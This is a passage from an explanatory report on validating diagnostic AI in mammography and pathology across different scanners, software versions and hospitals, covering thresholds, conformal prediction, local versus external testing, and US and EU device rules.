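| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |

Separate thresholds cut the overall share of flagged examinations from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised sensitivity from 83.8% to 85.4%. The team chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, so these figures somewhat overstate the gains.

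Even with its own threshold, the program found only 27 of the 35 cancers on the Philips machine, while the radiologists had found 33. Lowering the threshold further would catch more cancers but cause many more false alarms. The program's training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, so the Philips images may have been unlike most of them. Blum and colleagues conclude that some hospitals may have to stop using AI on certain machines. Although 35 cancers is a small sample, the result is reason enough for a hospital with that machine to run its own test before going further.

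### Flagging doubtful answers

A model that uses a threshold gives a diagnosis for every case. With conformal prediction, it can instead return "cancer", "benign", both or neither, and a pathologist takes over when it does not return a single diagnosis. Ji and colleagues suggest this method as a final safeguard against image problems that calibration does not correct.

The method compares each new slide with reference slides whose diagnoses are known. For each possible diagnosis *y*, it calculates

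$$p_y = \frac{1 + u_y}{1 + n_y}$$

Here *n*_y is the number of reference slides with that diagnosis, and *u*_y is how many of them look at least as untypical of it as the new slide does. If *p*_y is 0.05 or less, the method rules the diagnosis out. Suppose a laboratory has 99 cancer and 99 benign reference slides, and a low score is untypical of cancer and a high one of benign tissue:

| Score of the new slide | Cancers scoring as low | Benign slides scoring as high | *p* for cancer | *p* for benign | Answer |
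|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 30 | 0.02 | 0.31 | Benign |
| 0.45 | 9 | 7 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Both, so a pathologist decides |
| 0.90 | 60 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.01 | Cancer |

On average, the method wrongly rules out cancer for at most 5% of cancer slides, regardless of the model or how its scores are distributed. But this guarantee holds only if the new slides come from the same source as the reference slides, so reference slides from the developer's laboratory give a hospital no guarantee. If a new scanner added 0.50 to every score, for example, a benign slide that should score 0.40 would score 0.90, and the method would return a confident "cancer" result.

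The same calculation can reveal that the source has changed. If a hospital runs 100 of its own benign slides against the developer's reference slides, the method should rule out "benign" for about five of them. If it does so for 20, the local images differ in a way that affects the model, and the hospital needs local reference slides or a different remedy. A sudden rise in unanswered cases is also a warning, and the hospital can detect it without knowing the diagnoses. But the model may be unsafe even without such a rise, as the slide with a score of 0.90 shows.

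### Testing the scanner and the AI separately

Pathologists at Duke University developed an algorithm that finds glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, on rapidly frozen sections of donor kidneys. Its training images came from one Aperio scanner, but the laboratory that reads frozen sections uses a different Aperio scanner. William Jeck, a Duke pathologist, told CAP Today that he had expected the scanner to matter little because frozen sections vary so much anyway. Instead, performance "took a big hit". The account has no figures, so it is useful mainly as a warning that a hospital still needs a local test when its scanner comes from the same manufacturer.

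The Digital Pathology Association's 2026 *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence*, by Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, advises laboratories to validate the scanner first, whether people or software will read its images. The laboratory should then validate the AI separately for every scanner model it will use with the AI. If anyone can change the scanner's settings, such as focus or compression, the laboratory should state which settings the validation covers.

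Nathan Silberman, interviewed by Allerton (2026) in *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?*, gives a practical reason for testing the scanner and the AI separately. If a laboratory tests only the combination and gets a poor result, it cannot tell whether to repair the scanner or replace the AI. The scanner check covers colour, focus and resolution, while the AI check compares the AI's answers with diagnoses.

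The association does not ask for a full new accuracy study on each scanner. If the AI is validated on scanner A and a laboratory wants to use it on scanner B, the laboratory may scan the same slides on both and show that the AI gives equivalent answers. Silberman and colleagues give a kappa above 0.8 or identical categories for at least 95% of slides as examples of sufficient agreement, with stricter limits for riskier uses.

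These two limits can give very different results when cancer is uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 slides show cancer, and the AI classifies all 1,000 correctly on scanner A. On scanner B it misses 50 of the cancers and makes no other errors. The answers still agree on 95% of slides, although the AI now misses half of the cancers. Kappa is 0.64, so the AI would fail the kappa limit. A laboratory can also detect this problem by counting changed answers separately for cancer and benign slides.

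Comparing a model's answers across scanners does not test the laboratory's own staining if all the slides come from elsewhere. The hospital should therefore include its own slides, with diagnoses, and check the model's answers against the diagnoses as well as comparing them between scanners. The association normally recommends that at least three pathologists set the reference standard, but accepts that one may be enough when a single laboratory repeats a validation the manufacturer has already done.

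Hospitals mostly have to judge for themselves how many cases to use. Albert (2026) reports that the US rules for clinical laboratories do not specify a sample size for such studies. Jeck would want at least 60 cases, and preferably more, for a planned algorithm that detects heart transplant rejection. If all 60 were positive and the algorithm missed none, the true miss rate could still be nearly 5%, or nearly 10% if only 30 were positive.

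The Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 20 AI algorithms in its laboratories, also looks for conditions that make them fail. Jansen Seheult, who directs digital pathology and AI for blood diseases there, advises laboratories to try to "break the model" in any way they can. One Mayo model finds leukaemia cells among blood cells measured by a laser instrument, and the laboratory's director recognised that it did poorly on other tumours, such as mantle cell lymphoma. The laboratory also examined how wrong instrument voltages and new batches of reagent affected the model. A pathology department could similarly scan some slides out of focus on purpose or stain a few for too long.

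### The same machine can change

A validation can become out of date even if the hospital keeps the same scanner. A clear example comes from north-east Scotland, where researchers ran a breast screening program called Mia on 55,916 examinations from 2016 to 2019. All the mammography machines were the same Hologic model, which Mia had not been used with before.

Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests at the threshold supplied, while the screening service actually recalled 5.0%. The AUC was 0.95, so the program ranked the women well and the threshold was the main problem. The vendor set a new threshold using 16,204 local examinations, including 200 cancers.

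A second problem became apparent with the new threshold. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% before the machines' Hologic software was updated from version 1.7 to 1.8, and between 24% and 39% afterwards. Mia had not changed, and the human readers' recall rate hardly moved. Four machines were updated on different dates, and the recall rate on each jumped after its own update, so a change in the women attending is very unlikely to explain the rise. With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia's recall rate was 13.0%, still more than twice the first human reader's 5.4%, although Mia also flagged more of the 303 cancers found at screening (277, against the first reader's 261).

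Those images are old, but newer products have the same problem. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system at two London screening services in 2023. The system ran silently, scoring each examination without influencing anyone's care. The team had set the system's threshold using data from 2016.

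| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI recall rate, first threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI recall rate, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The team changed the threshold after about two weeks, mainly because of the high recall rates. The AUC was 0.98, the same as in the earlier data, so the ranking was still as accurate after the seven-year gap. A hospital can check the recall rate quickly because it doesn't need final diagnoses. But the recall rate doesn't show how many cancers a higher threshold will miss, and the two services together had only 73 cancers to check this with.

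A weekly chart would reveal a sudden threefold rise like the one in Scotland, but slow drift is much harder to notice, and a gradual loss of sensitivity could go unnoticed for months. During the last four weeks, Service 1 screened about 470 women a week, perhaps three or four of whom had cancer. With so few women, chance alone would move a recall rate of 6.7% between about 4% and 9% from week to week. Kelly and colleagues also found large real differences between the groups of women screened each week.

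Pathology laboratories have an advantage because they can scan the same glass slides again. A laboratory could keep a set of control slides and run them after every repair or software update, and at regular intervals in between. As in the rescan experiments, even a few changed answers would be informative. The slides fade, so the laboratory would have to replace them from time to time. It would also need to cut and stain fresh control sections to detect a change in the stain.

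### Can local tests replace external ones?

In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue for replacing external validation with tests at each hospital, before a model goes into use and regularly afterwards. They say external validation "may not even be necessary" for showing that a model is reliable.

They mainly argue that a few outside datasets, which researchers often choose because they are available, cannot represent all the places where a company will sell its product. A good score at one hospital supports a claim about that hospital's patients at the time of the test. They also object that AUC does not show whether using the model would improve care, which depends on what each hospital does with the model's results.

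Youssef and colleagues propose that, in place of external validation, hospitals test models on their own past records, run them silently, fine-tune them on the data collected and keep monitoring them. Their leading example is a sepsis model from Epic, which sells software for patient records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic then announced that it would fit a new version to each site.

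There is a strong case for local testing, supported by the Scottish and London results, but a weaker one for dropping external tests. Researchers revealed the failure of Epic's model by testing it outside the health systems that Epic had used and publishing the results. Hospitals that had not yet bought the model could learn from them.

A local test also cannot show which of two products is more robust. Suppose both are 92% accurate at a hospital today, but at ten other hospitals one ranges from 88% to 93% and the other from 60% to 95%. The first is the safer choice if the hospital expects to change its scanner or stain, but only tests at many sites can reveal that. Those tests also help narrow the choice when a hospital cannot test every product on the market. Many hospitals could not collect enough cancers for even one precise test.

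Much of the argument also rests on models that use what Youssef and colleagues call operational inputs, information about how a hospital delivers care. They point out that a model predicting readmission should not be expected to perform equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai, because the hospitals work so differently. Those differences matter much less when a model reads prostate biopsies. A slide that shows cancer in Mumbai would also show cancer in Palo Alto, so a model that recognises it in only one of those places has a fault that developers should try to correct.

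If every hospital fine-tuned the model, each would have its own version, and the published accuracy would no longer describe any of them. Ji and colleagues regard such site-by-site changes as a problem for device regulation and validation. Moving a threshold is a much smaller change and easier to check. For most hospitals, it makes sense to choose a product using external results, then use a local test to decide whether to switch it on.

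### Reporting guidelines and device rules

A hospital can compare itself with a published test only if the researchers describe the test properly. Under TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 reporting guideline for prediction models, researchers should report the number and location of the centres and any differences between the development and evaluation data. It has no separate item for scanners. STARD-AI, the 2025 guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, adds items on the dataset and on the AI being tested. For medical images, the CLAIM checklist of Tejani and colleagues is more specific about equipment. All three cover only reporting and don't require a test at a minimum number of hospitals or on a minimum number of scanners, so researchers can follow them and still describe only a matched test.

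In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI products that companies sell for diagnosis, and it can authorise a product for use with only certain scanners. When it authorised Paige Prostate, a cancer detection program, in 2021, it limited the program to images from the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner because the performance data came from that system. A hospital should therefore check that a product's current authorisation covers the hospital's own scanner.

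The FDA does not normally regulate how a laboratory uses a device, and in 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the agency's attempt to regulate tests that laboratories develop themselves. Those tests are still subject to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, federal rules that require laboratories to verify or establish a test's performance but leave the study design largely to them. A hospital that uses an AI product on a scanner not covered by its authorisation therefore takes on much of the work of showing that the product is accurate on that scanner.

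In the European Union, AI that makes diagnoses from tissue samples comes under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation. Manufacturers must provide evidence of analytical and clinical performance and keep collecting it after the product is on sale. For most products with a large effect on care, an independent organisation called a notified body reviews that evidence. If a manufacturer intends its product to work with other equipment, such as a scanner, the whole combination must be safe and perform as specified. The label or instructions must state any restrictions on the combination, so a hospital should check there whether its scanner is covered.
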